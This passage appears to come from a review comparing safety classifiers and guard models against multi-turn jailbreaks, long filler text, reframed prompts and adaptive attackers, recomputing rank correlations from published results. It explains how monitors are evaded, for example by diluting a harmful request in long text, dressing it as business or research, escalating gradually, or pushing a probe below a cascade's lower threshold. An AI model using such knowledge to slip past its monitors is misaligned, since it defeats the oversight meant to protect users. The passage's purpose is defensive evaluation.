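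The researchers tested it on their own set of conversations with hidden harmful intent, along with harmless ones. A miss in the table is a harmful conversation that reached the critical reply without being blocked.

| Monitor | Harmless traffic flagged | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the critical turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (8B) | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.7% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
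| GPT-5.2, prompted | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 97.7% | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, simpler fine-tuning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate (Qwen3-4B) | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard flagged almost nothing. The prompted gpt-oss-120b flagged almost everything, so its low miss rate means little.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both monitors start from the same language model and flag about the same share of harmless traffic. TurnGate cut misses from 37.9% to 17.7%, but about 13 points of that 20-point drop became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the critical turn. Judging by the time-sensitive score, which gives partial credit for early blocks, TurnGate's early blocks came on average less than halfway to the critical turn.

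Early blocks stop the attack, but at that point the conversation doesn't yet contain enough to cause harm and may look much like an innocent one. This helps explain why TurnGate also flagged one in six harmless cases. An operator with mostly ordinary users would find that rate hard to accept.

TurnGate needs knowledge of the subject to judge whether the information is sufficient, so it is weaker in unfamiliar fields. Its time-sensitive score was 0.602 on the main test but fell to 0.397 when the researchers trained it on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it scored 0.474 and flagged 26% of harmless traffic.

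The researchers also tested TurnGate in live conversations against automated attackers that searched for ways past it. The attackers succeeded less often against TurnGate than against any of the other monitors, even as they got more attempts. Neither CRA-Net nor the path classifier was tested against an attacker that reacted to its decisions.

### Compressing the conversation

Reading a long history at every turn takes a lot of computation, which compression reduces. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) keeps only the user's messages and formats them as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a block that resembles computer code. For Qwen3Guard, the bulleted version reduced the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173.

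Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, with an average of 10.6 user turns. Kim trained and tested the baseline versions on full conversations. The table gives recall, averaged over three training runs, on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks.

| Guard | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
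| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The headline result is Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall on conversations compressed to bullets, 38.9 points above its baseline. Compression helped only in this one of the nine combinations, and it lowered recall by an average of 33 points in the other eight. Nemotron achieved the best result, using the full conversation. The baselines also read the whole conversation, so the experiment compares two forms of conversation-level classification and doesn't show whether either outperforms a message-level classifier.

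Qwen3Guard's success with bullets is also hard to explain as better understanding of the conversation, because its verdict seems to depend heavily on small details of format. Recall was 60 points lower with the numbered list, which contains the same user messages in the same order. When Kim trained the guard on all three formats together, recall on the bulleted version dropped to 31.4%.

Details of the training runs add to the doubt. The Qwen3Guard baseline scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while the Llama Guard baseline ranged from 65.8% to 91.5%. The Qwen3Guard runs with bulleted text also used different random seeds from the other runs. None of this proves an error, but the main comparison needs another run under identical conditions.

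The SafeDialBench results include no false-alarm rates. Kim reports false alarms only for Llama Guard 3, on a separate set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. With bulleted text, the classifier caught 98.0% of those attacks and flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations, but it caught only 24.1% of the SafeDialBench attacks in the same format. Both tests used multi-turn conversations, yet the smaller one alone would have suggested that the classifier was nearly perfect.

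This compression method also discards the chatbot's replies. Kim acknowledges that these may contain relevant context, such as the first signs that the chatbot is complying. Kim did not test the method against attackers who know how it works.

### Real chats and human-written attacks

Conversational Risk Accumulation also tested its detectors on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, because the harmless conversations in an artificial benchmark may differ a lot from ordinary traffic. One version of CRA-Net, trained with an extra penalty so that it wouldn't rely on the type of attack, flagged all 1,000 at the threshold meant to catch 90% of the attacks. The paper reports that when the threshold was raised from 0.476 to 0.492, this version flagged none of the real conversations and caught every attack in the test set.

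There are two reasons to doubt this result. The researchers chose the new threshold using the same 1,000 chats they used to count false alarms, so those chats can't serve as an independent check. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% when the threshold goes up, which is impossible if both figures describe the same conversations and scores.

Other false-alarm figures in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* conflict, including the 11.6% mentioned earlier. For thresholds set on the original three-type benchmark, the text gives 11.6% for the standard CRA-Net and zero for the version with the extra penalty, but a table gives zero for the standard version and 60% for the one with the penalty.

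The researchers also tested detectors on attacks written by people. They used 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns.

| Detector | AUROC, artificial conversations | AUROC, human-written attacks and real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guards scored almost the same on the artificial benchmark but 30 points apart on the human-written attacks. A near-perfect score on one set of whole conversations did not predict performance on another. But the attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

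CRA-Net, trained only on artificial conversations, still ranked conversations fairly well on this test, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold chosen on artificial data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%.

The people who proposed each detector also ran the comparison in all four projects. They also created the test conversations for PsychoPass and TurnGate, and for most of the tests of CRA-Net. The *PsychoPass* paper links to its code, and Kim reports releasing the trained guards and the evaluation code, so other groups can check those results. The CRA-Net researchers say they will release their benchmark with the final version of their paper.

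## Comparisons of many systems: does the clean ranking survive?

Two small guards scored almost the same on artificial conversations and 30 points apart on human-written ones, so a clean ranking can fail. To find out how often it fails, researchers need many classifiers, each tested on the same easy inputs and the same hard ones. Two sets of published results come close, one on long text and the other on newly written single prompts, but neither includes a long dialogue with an adaptive attacker. The rank correlations and intervals below are calculated from the published scores and were not reported by the researchers.

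### Fifteen guard settings in longer text

When n systems have no tied scores, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The table applies it to the guards that Chen and colleagues tested on unsafe samples buried in harmless Wikipedia text.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
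| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 50.3% | 1, 2 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 44.5% | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% | 3, 4 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 4, 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 84.6% | 18.4% | 5, 7 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 68.9% | 6, 1 | 25 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% | 32.4% | 7, 5 | 4 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 8, 8 | 0 |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77.2% | 14.6% | 9, 9 | 0 |
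| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 10, 10 | 0 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 25.1% | 11, 6 | 25 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 56.5% | 10.3% | 12, 11 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 7.3% | 13, 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, loose | 51.5% | 8.1% | 14, 12 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 0.0% | 15, 15 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 166, so ρ = 1 − 996/3,360, or 0.70. Of the 105 pairs of rows, 85 keep their order. The ranking changes less over shorter stretches of text. The correlation is 0.92 between 256 and 1,024 words, 0.68 at 4,096 words and 0.65 at 16,384.

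WildGuard alone accounts for 100 of the 166. The correlation for the other 14 rows is 0.89. At the longest length, WildGuard gave unreadable output about 40% of the time and labelled nearly everything else safe. Its recall at 256 words was the fourth best and did not predict this failure. The 0.89 therefore describes the typical guard, but a buyer couldn't have known in advance to exclude WildGuard and might well have chosen it.

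Unreadable output explains much of the reordering. Among the 11 rows whose verdicts stayed readable, the correlation is 0.98, though this figure is inflated because it excludes guards based on how they behaved in the hard test. The other four rows include the three guards that moved the most. An operator can check for unreadable output without labelled data by running long texts through the guard.

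Some of the agreement comes from thresholds. A guard that flags readily will have high recall on both short and long text, whether or not it is good at telling safe from unsafe. The table also lists two Qwen3Guard models twice, once in each mode, and the strict mode must have higher recall than the loose one at every length. The correlation is 0.65 with only these models' strict rows and 0.69 with only their loose rows. A fairer test ranks the guards by the average of their unsafe and safe recall, so that a guard gains nothing by flagging everything. On that measure, the correlation is 0.48 for all 15 rows and 0.90 for the 11 with readable verdicts.

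Even when the ranking is well preserved, a buyer who relies on it can choose the wrong product. PolyGuard had the highest recall at 256 words, but at the longest length its recall was 50.3%, against 68.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard, which started in sixth place. PolyGuard also flagged a third of the safe samples at 256 words, so it led on short text partly because it flagged more samples overall.

### Nine guards and newly written prompts

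Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, changed the unsafe message itself instead of adding harmless filler. The study tested ten guard models on 1,445 single prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as legitimate business or research. The table covers the nine guards for which Young lists both scores.

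| Guard | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
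| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Every guard did worse on the new prompts, and the top-ranked guard fell the most, by 57 points. The squared rank differences add up to 108, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 648/720 = 0.10. Only 19 of the 36 pairs of guards keep their order, compared with 18 expected by chance. The missing tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard, had the lowest overall accuracy. If it came last on both sets, the correlation would rise to 0.35.

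The two sets also contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, beating all nine guards. The two guards that did best on the new prompts, the small Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2, wrongly blocked the largest share of harmless prompts, over a third. Those errors lower a guard's score much more on the public set than on the new one.

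Young's other figures allow a rough comparison of recall alone. Qwen3Guard caught 767 (82.0%) of the 935 harmful prompts. It labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly, and if about 9 of those were harmless, it caught 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts (30%) and 727 of the 800 public ones (91%). The same steps for all nine guards give a rank correlation of about 0.57 between recall on the public prompts and recall on the new ones. Because each guard's score on the ten new harmless prompts is a guess, the true value could be from 0.33 to 0.73. So the clean ranking of recall probably held in part, and the correlation of 0.10 is low in large part because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed.

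Unreadable verdicts complicate this comparison too. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. It labelled 49.9% of the harmful prompts correctly, but in Young's error analysis it let only 12.5% through. It neither flagged nor passed the other 38% or so, presumably because Young's software could not read the output. In 11.1% of cases, the guard answered the request as a chatbot would. For an operator who blocks every prompt without a clear "safe" verdict, this guard would be much stricter than its accuracy suggests.

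The change of mix can't explain why Qwen3Guard's estimated recall fell from 91% to 30%. Young suggests that the developers may have trained it on the public tests, but says the results don't prove this. The new prompts are also harder, because they state the harmful purpose less openly and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. New prompts in the plain style of the public tests would help separate these explanations. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of those, the framing would be the problem. A sharp drop would suggest that the public prompts had leaked into its training data.

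Guards that are less sensitive to the wording of their instructions don't seem to have smaller drops on new prompts either. Young tested five guards with seven instruction templates and proposes this stability as a possible sign that a guard generalises. But Qwen3Guard was the most stable, varying by 1.0 point, and had the largest drop. Across the five guards, the rank correlation between stability and a small drop is −0.2.

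### How much the two correlations can bear

With so few guards, both correlations are very uncertain. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval by converting ρ into

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For ρ = 0.70 and 15 rows, z is 0.87, and 1.96 standard errors on either side gives 0.30 to 1.43. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.29 to 0.89. For Young's nine guards, the interval around 0.10 runs from −0.60 to 0.72. The estimate of 0.57 for recall alone has an interval of −0.16 to 0.89, before counting the guesswork about harmless prompts.

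The difference between the correlations of 0.70 and 0.10 is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. Testing about 50 classifiers would narrow the interval around 0.70 to 0.52 to 0.82, if the correlation stayed the same. That would rule out a clean ranking with no predictive value, but it wouldn't establish that the ranking predicts reliability very well. Fifty variations on three or four base models would provide much less evidence, because the formula assumes independent systems. The 15 rows already violate that assumption because four of them come from two models, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

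If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that filler and reframing test different skills. With filler, the guard still has to recognise a standard unsafe message, as in the clean test, but with less of its attention on that message. Reframing changes what the guard has to recognise. Five guards appear in both studies and can be compared directly, using Qwen3Guard's strict-mode results for the long texts.

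| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 87.9% | 33.5% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 14.5% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

The two easy tests rank these five guards in nearly the same order (correlation 0.9), but the two hard tests rank them differently (−0.2). WildGuard did best on the new prompts and missed almost everything in the longest texts. Five guards is a very small sample, and using Qwen3Guard's loose mode would change the correlations to 0.2 and −0.7. But WildGuard's results alone show that a guard can handle one kind of difficulty and fail on another, and a hostile dialogue can combine both.

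### Test data from unfamiliar sources

Young suspected, but could not confirm, that familiarity with the public prompts inflated the clean scores. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a related effect by controlling the training data. The classifiers are probes that use the activations of four chat models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to separate harmless prompts from attacks. The data consist of 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, and 47% of the samples are malicious.

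The usual way to test such a probe is to mix all the datasets, train on most of the samples and test on the rest. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, repeating the process for each dataset.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with mixed data and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. This means it ranked 0.4% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Across the four chat models, the difference between the two AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

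The probes had partly learned to recognise where a sample came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so any feature that identifies one of those sources also reveals the label. A separate classifier identified a sample's source with 96.6% accuracy. Shortcuts also affected five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text, where accuracy fell by 12.5 points when the whole dataset was left out of training.

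To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many features that are easier to interpret. For each feature *j*, the classifier learns a weight w_j from all the data and a weight w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio of the two over all the datasets:

r_j = min_i (w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j).

If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when a collection of office emails is left out, its retention is 0.15, and it was probably helping the classifier recognise office emails rather than attacks. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the chat model. Reweighting the samples, balancing the classes and two other standard remedies did not close the gap.

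The ranking of probe designs also changed from one missing dataset to another. One design reads the chat model's state at the last token of the user's message, and another reads it at the token just before the reply begins. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the first design was 43% accurate and the second 65%. On LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, the first was 71% accurate and the second 29%.

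Fomin used short, fixed prompts, so the gap measures only the effect of unfamiliar sources, not of long conversations or an attacker who reacts. If a vendor drew its training and test data from the same collections, its clean score may therefore overstate performance even on a buyer's first-turn messages.

### Fifteen chat models at one turn and many

The only comparisons of similar size for adversarial conversations involve chat models rather than classifiers. They measure how often an attacker gets the model to comply, which may hint at whether single-turn results predict multi-turn ones.

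In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies without any added safety filters. They ran 2,006 single prompts on each model and 6,986 attacks in multi-turn conversations across all the models. Both work at Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems.

| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
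| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
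| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Some of the single-turn figures come from outside the report's text. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The three approximate figures are calculated from combined scores in Cisco's public ranking, which weights single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally. Shvartsman quotes these scores in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, has a combined score of 89.1 and resisted 87.8% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted about 90.4% of single-turn attacks. For two Claude models, only Cisco's range for the whole Claude family is available.

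The rank correlation is between 0.47 and 0.51, depending on where those two models rank on single prompts. Its 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.80. As with WildGuard, a single system has a large influence. Without Nova 2 Lite, which ranked twelfth on single prompts and first in conversations, the correlation would be about 0.67.

Attack success rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower in conversations than on single prompts. This doesn't show that the models became safer as a conversation went on, because the single prompts and multi-turn attacks are separate collections, and the Cisco team deliberately included single prompts with high success rates. The Nova models may be weak against tricks that are common in one collection and rare in the other. The same caution applies to the 12 models that did worse in conversations.

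No simple correction converts a model's single-turn attack success rate into its multi-turn rate. Under multi-turn attack, the rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4, fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro and by about a third for the two small GPT-5.4 models, but it fell by three quarters for Nova 2 Lite. In Cisco's earlier test of eight models with public weights, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates, which is too wide a range for an operator to predict one from the other.

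Sampling error accounts for some of the reordering. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so the margin of error for the safer models is roughly 3 percentage points. Most of the order among the six models between 11.2% and 13.5% is therefore noise. The margin may be larger, because each model's attacks come from fewer than 100 conversations and attacks in the same conversation probably succeed or fail together.

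Some reversals are far too large for that explanation. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.6% of the time against its Mini version, but multi-turn attacks succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.4. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered attack success by 10 percentage points on single prompts and by 45 points in conversations, so a single-turn test would have greatly understated the benefit.

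### Equal starts and late differences

Sheoran and Hao's medical dialogues show that a tie at the first turn can be a poor predictor of how models compare later. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions and then faced the same automated attacker.

| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

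The difference was 3 points at turn 1, well within chance (p = 0.43), and 75 points by turn 4. Claude seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign. According to a manual reading of the transcripts, it openly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. GPT-4.1-mini often gave in to messages that merely restated the request.

Claude's result depends on the attacker, however. Claude's rate of unsafe replies at turn 2 rose from 28.3% against the original attacker to 49.4% when another copy of Claude wrote the hostile messages. Later turns of that test are unusable because the attacking copy kept refusing to continue. A ranking from one automated attacker may therefore not hold for another, even at the same turn.

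Models can also tie because the first-turn test is too easy. In Salmani and Lewis's test of very long conversations, three open models gave safe first replies almost every time. The table shows how often the first, sixth and fifty-first replies were safe, for one harmful request about medical treatment and one about weapons.

| Model and subject | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
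| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 (26B), medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 (26B), weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the weapons request, all three models scored 100% at the start, so the clean scores did not rank them. On the medical request, the model that started at 100% dropped to second place. Each first-reply score in the short version of the test is based on only 20 replies, so the difference between 90% and 85% is a single reply.

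Scores at the sixth reply predicted scores at the fifty-first much better than the clean test did. The models ranked in the same order at both points on both requests, and every model lost a further 16 to 23 points between them. If that pattern held more widely, a short hostile conversation would predict both the ranking and the scores in a long one far better than a clean test does. Three models and two requests are too few to establish this. Each model also faced an attacker built from its own weights, so the three didn't face the same attacker.

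### Refusals and classifier errors

Classifiers are likely to resemble chat models in some ways, because guard models and prompted classifiers are themselves language models. They too may fail to account for an early message in a long input.

But a chat model also reads its own earlier answers, and Salmani and Lewis suggest that each concession it makes there makes the next one more likely. A classifier normally doesn't see its past verdicts, so it has no concessions to build on. The attackers in these tests also wrote their messages to persuade the chat model, and messages that succeed may be easy for a classifier to recognise.

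The scores also measure different things. None of the three chat-model comparisons includes harmless conversations, so a chat model that refused every request would come first in all of them, whereas a classifier that flagged everything would be useless.

Sheoran and Hao tested GPT-4.1-mini as both a chatbot and a safety classifier against the same kind of attack. The chatbot's share of unsafe replies more than doubled over four turns, but the classifier still flagged nearly every hostile message at the fourth turn. A chat model becoming less safe during a conversation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier built on it would become less reliable.

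## Reports from developers who run classifiers in production

Companies that run classifiers on live services can test them on real users, whom outside researchers can only simulate. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published on how their safeguards perform in long or hostile conversations. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detail and separately test several of the changes that occur in such conversations.

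### The Gemini probes on harder inputs

The researchers built activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chat model from 2025. They trained most designs on 3,175 examples, all of them short except for 41 multi-turn attacks. They set each probe's threshold using other short inputs and measured errors on nine test sets. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

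| Test set | Mean probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | | |
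| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn cybersecurity talk | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on short attacks. The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini and twice as many of the rewritten attacks in the red-teaming set, but it missed fewer long attacks and existing jailbreaks. The attention probe was only 1.4 points worse than either on short attacks, but it missed 88% of the long ones. A buyer who saw only the short-attack results could not have predicted these differences.

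The multi-turn test was small. The percentages are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations, so Flash's higher false-alarm rate amounts to five more harmless conversations flagged as attacks.

The full results cover 16 classifiers, including three prompted Gemini models. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between misses on short attacks and misses on each harder set is 0.47 for long attacks, 0.39 for multi-turn attacks, 0.44 for existing jailbreaks and 0.57 for automated red teaming. The 95% interval for the multi-turn correlation is about −0.13 to 0.74, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the probes are variants of one design. Thresholds also affect the ranking, since the two probes that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks flagged more than 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Ranking the classifiers by the average of their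 misses and their false alarms on cybersecurity questions, to account for this, still gives a correlation of only 0.46 between short and multi-turn inputs.

The researchers' method of selecting probes also indicates how much short inputs can predict. They trained 100 copies of each probe design from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on short validation inputs. Across ten designs, this lowered the combined error on the nine test sets by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median copy. Choosing the best copy by its test results would have lowered it by 2.1 points. Some of that larger gain is luck, but for one design, selecting on short inputs produced a copy slightly worse than the median.

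The researchers write that one version of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results table Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest combined error, at 2.04%, against 2.50% for that version and 2.64% for the version in the table above. The combined errors also match a weight of 2 for each miss rate, not the 5 stated in the method. With a weight of 5, Flash's combined error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%. The researchers warn that many of their results have large error bars, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, describes the two better than "outperforms".

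### Averages, maxima and windows

The long test prompts from ordinary traffic average more than 900,000 tokens and are nearly all code, and the researchers built the long attacks in a similar way. Suppose a harmful request takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, or one token in 10,000. If the harmless tokens score −1 on average, the request's tokens would have to average about +10,000 to bring the mean above zero. The mean probe therefore missed almost every long attack.

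An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together still receive most of the weight, as they do in guard models.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The probe processes the chat model's internal state at token *j* into a shorter list of numbers, y_j, and scores it with several sets of learned weights, v_h. The total is

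Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

If a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, adding harmless text can't lower the score unless it changes the internal states at the harmful tokens. Three probes of this kind caught all the long attacks, but they also flagged 6.5%, 44% and 82% of the long ordinary prompts, because each additional token is another chance of a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a probe would flag 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

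The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

max_t (Σ α_j·v_j / Σ α_j), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t,

where v_j is now the score of token *j* and α_j its attention weight. One odd token usually has to share the window with nine ordinary ones, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. A harmful request fills the whole window and keeps its high score however long the rest of the prompt is.

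Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts, but training it took 22 times as many resources.

Compared with the plain attention probe, both remedies cut misses on long attacks from 88% to between 1% and 3%, but they did little against the other kinds of attack. Misses fell only from 36% to between 26% and 29% on multi-turn attacks, and from 43% to between 36% and 42% on automated red teaming. Multi-turn attacks in this test begin innocently and become openly malicious, so the probe has to recognise a different kind of content as well as find it. Solving the length problem therefore doesn't mean the probe will work equally well in hostile dialogue.

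Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Their red-teaming set supports the first claim, even though it contains only fixed, one-time rewrites. An attacker who can keep trying after a block should do at least as well.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

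Because a probe takes so little compute, an operator can run it on all traffic and use a larger model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. In such a cascade, the software treats an input as safe if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as unsafe if it is above an upper one. It sends everything in between to a prompted language model, whose classification is final.

The best combination of the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower combined error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. They report in one place that the best cascade passes 8% of inputs to Flash, and in another that it passes about 3%. They also found the best settings partly by plotting results on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

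The cascade doesn't protect against attacks that the probe confidently labels safe, because the larger model never receives them. An attacker only has to push the probe's score below the lower threshold. Lowering that threshold would catch more of these attacks but use more compute, because more ordinary traffic would go to the larger model. A cascade's average error on a fixed test set doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get past the probe.

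Google has used these findings to deploy probes on its public Gemini services, but the published error rates come from the test sets. The researchers also tested the probes only on inputs, so they did not measure whether a probe could flag an answer while the chat model was still writing it.

### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic and under attack

Anthropic's exchange classifier also works as part of a cascade. In the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe screens first, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate exchange classifier. Anthropic reports a compute overhead of about 1% for this system. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the first version, gave an overhead of 23.7%.

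That first version also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. With so few, sampling error alone could put the true increase between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 points. For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate over the first week of deployment, a much larger sample that includes whatever real users wrote.

A classifier's refusal rate on live traffic is an upper limit on its rate of false alarms. If it blocks one exchange in 1,000, it wrongly blocks at most one in 1,000, and possibly fewer, because some of the blocked exchanges may have been harmful. The refusal rate doesn't measure missed attacks, so a classifier could have a low rate and still miss every attack.

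To estimate misses, the researchers compared how well four generations of the system withstood human attackers. They measured the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the average hours needed to find one, and the shortest time to the first. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which excludes people who were not seriously attacking. Leaving out harmless queries also raises the number of vulnerabilities per thousand, so this choice doesn't make the system look better. The production version was the most robust of the four.

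This is closer to a hostile dialogue than any of the Gemini test sets, because the attackers see what the system blocks and can change their approach. But the result still depends on who is attacking and for how long. Anthropic later compared an automated attacker with the people in its bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The bounties ran from April to September 2026 and used eight questions to test three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

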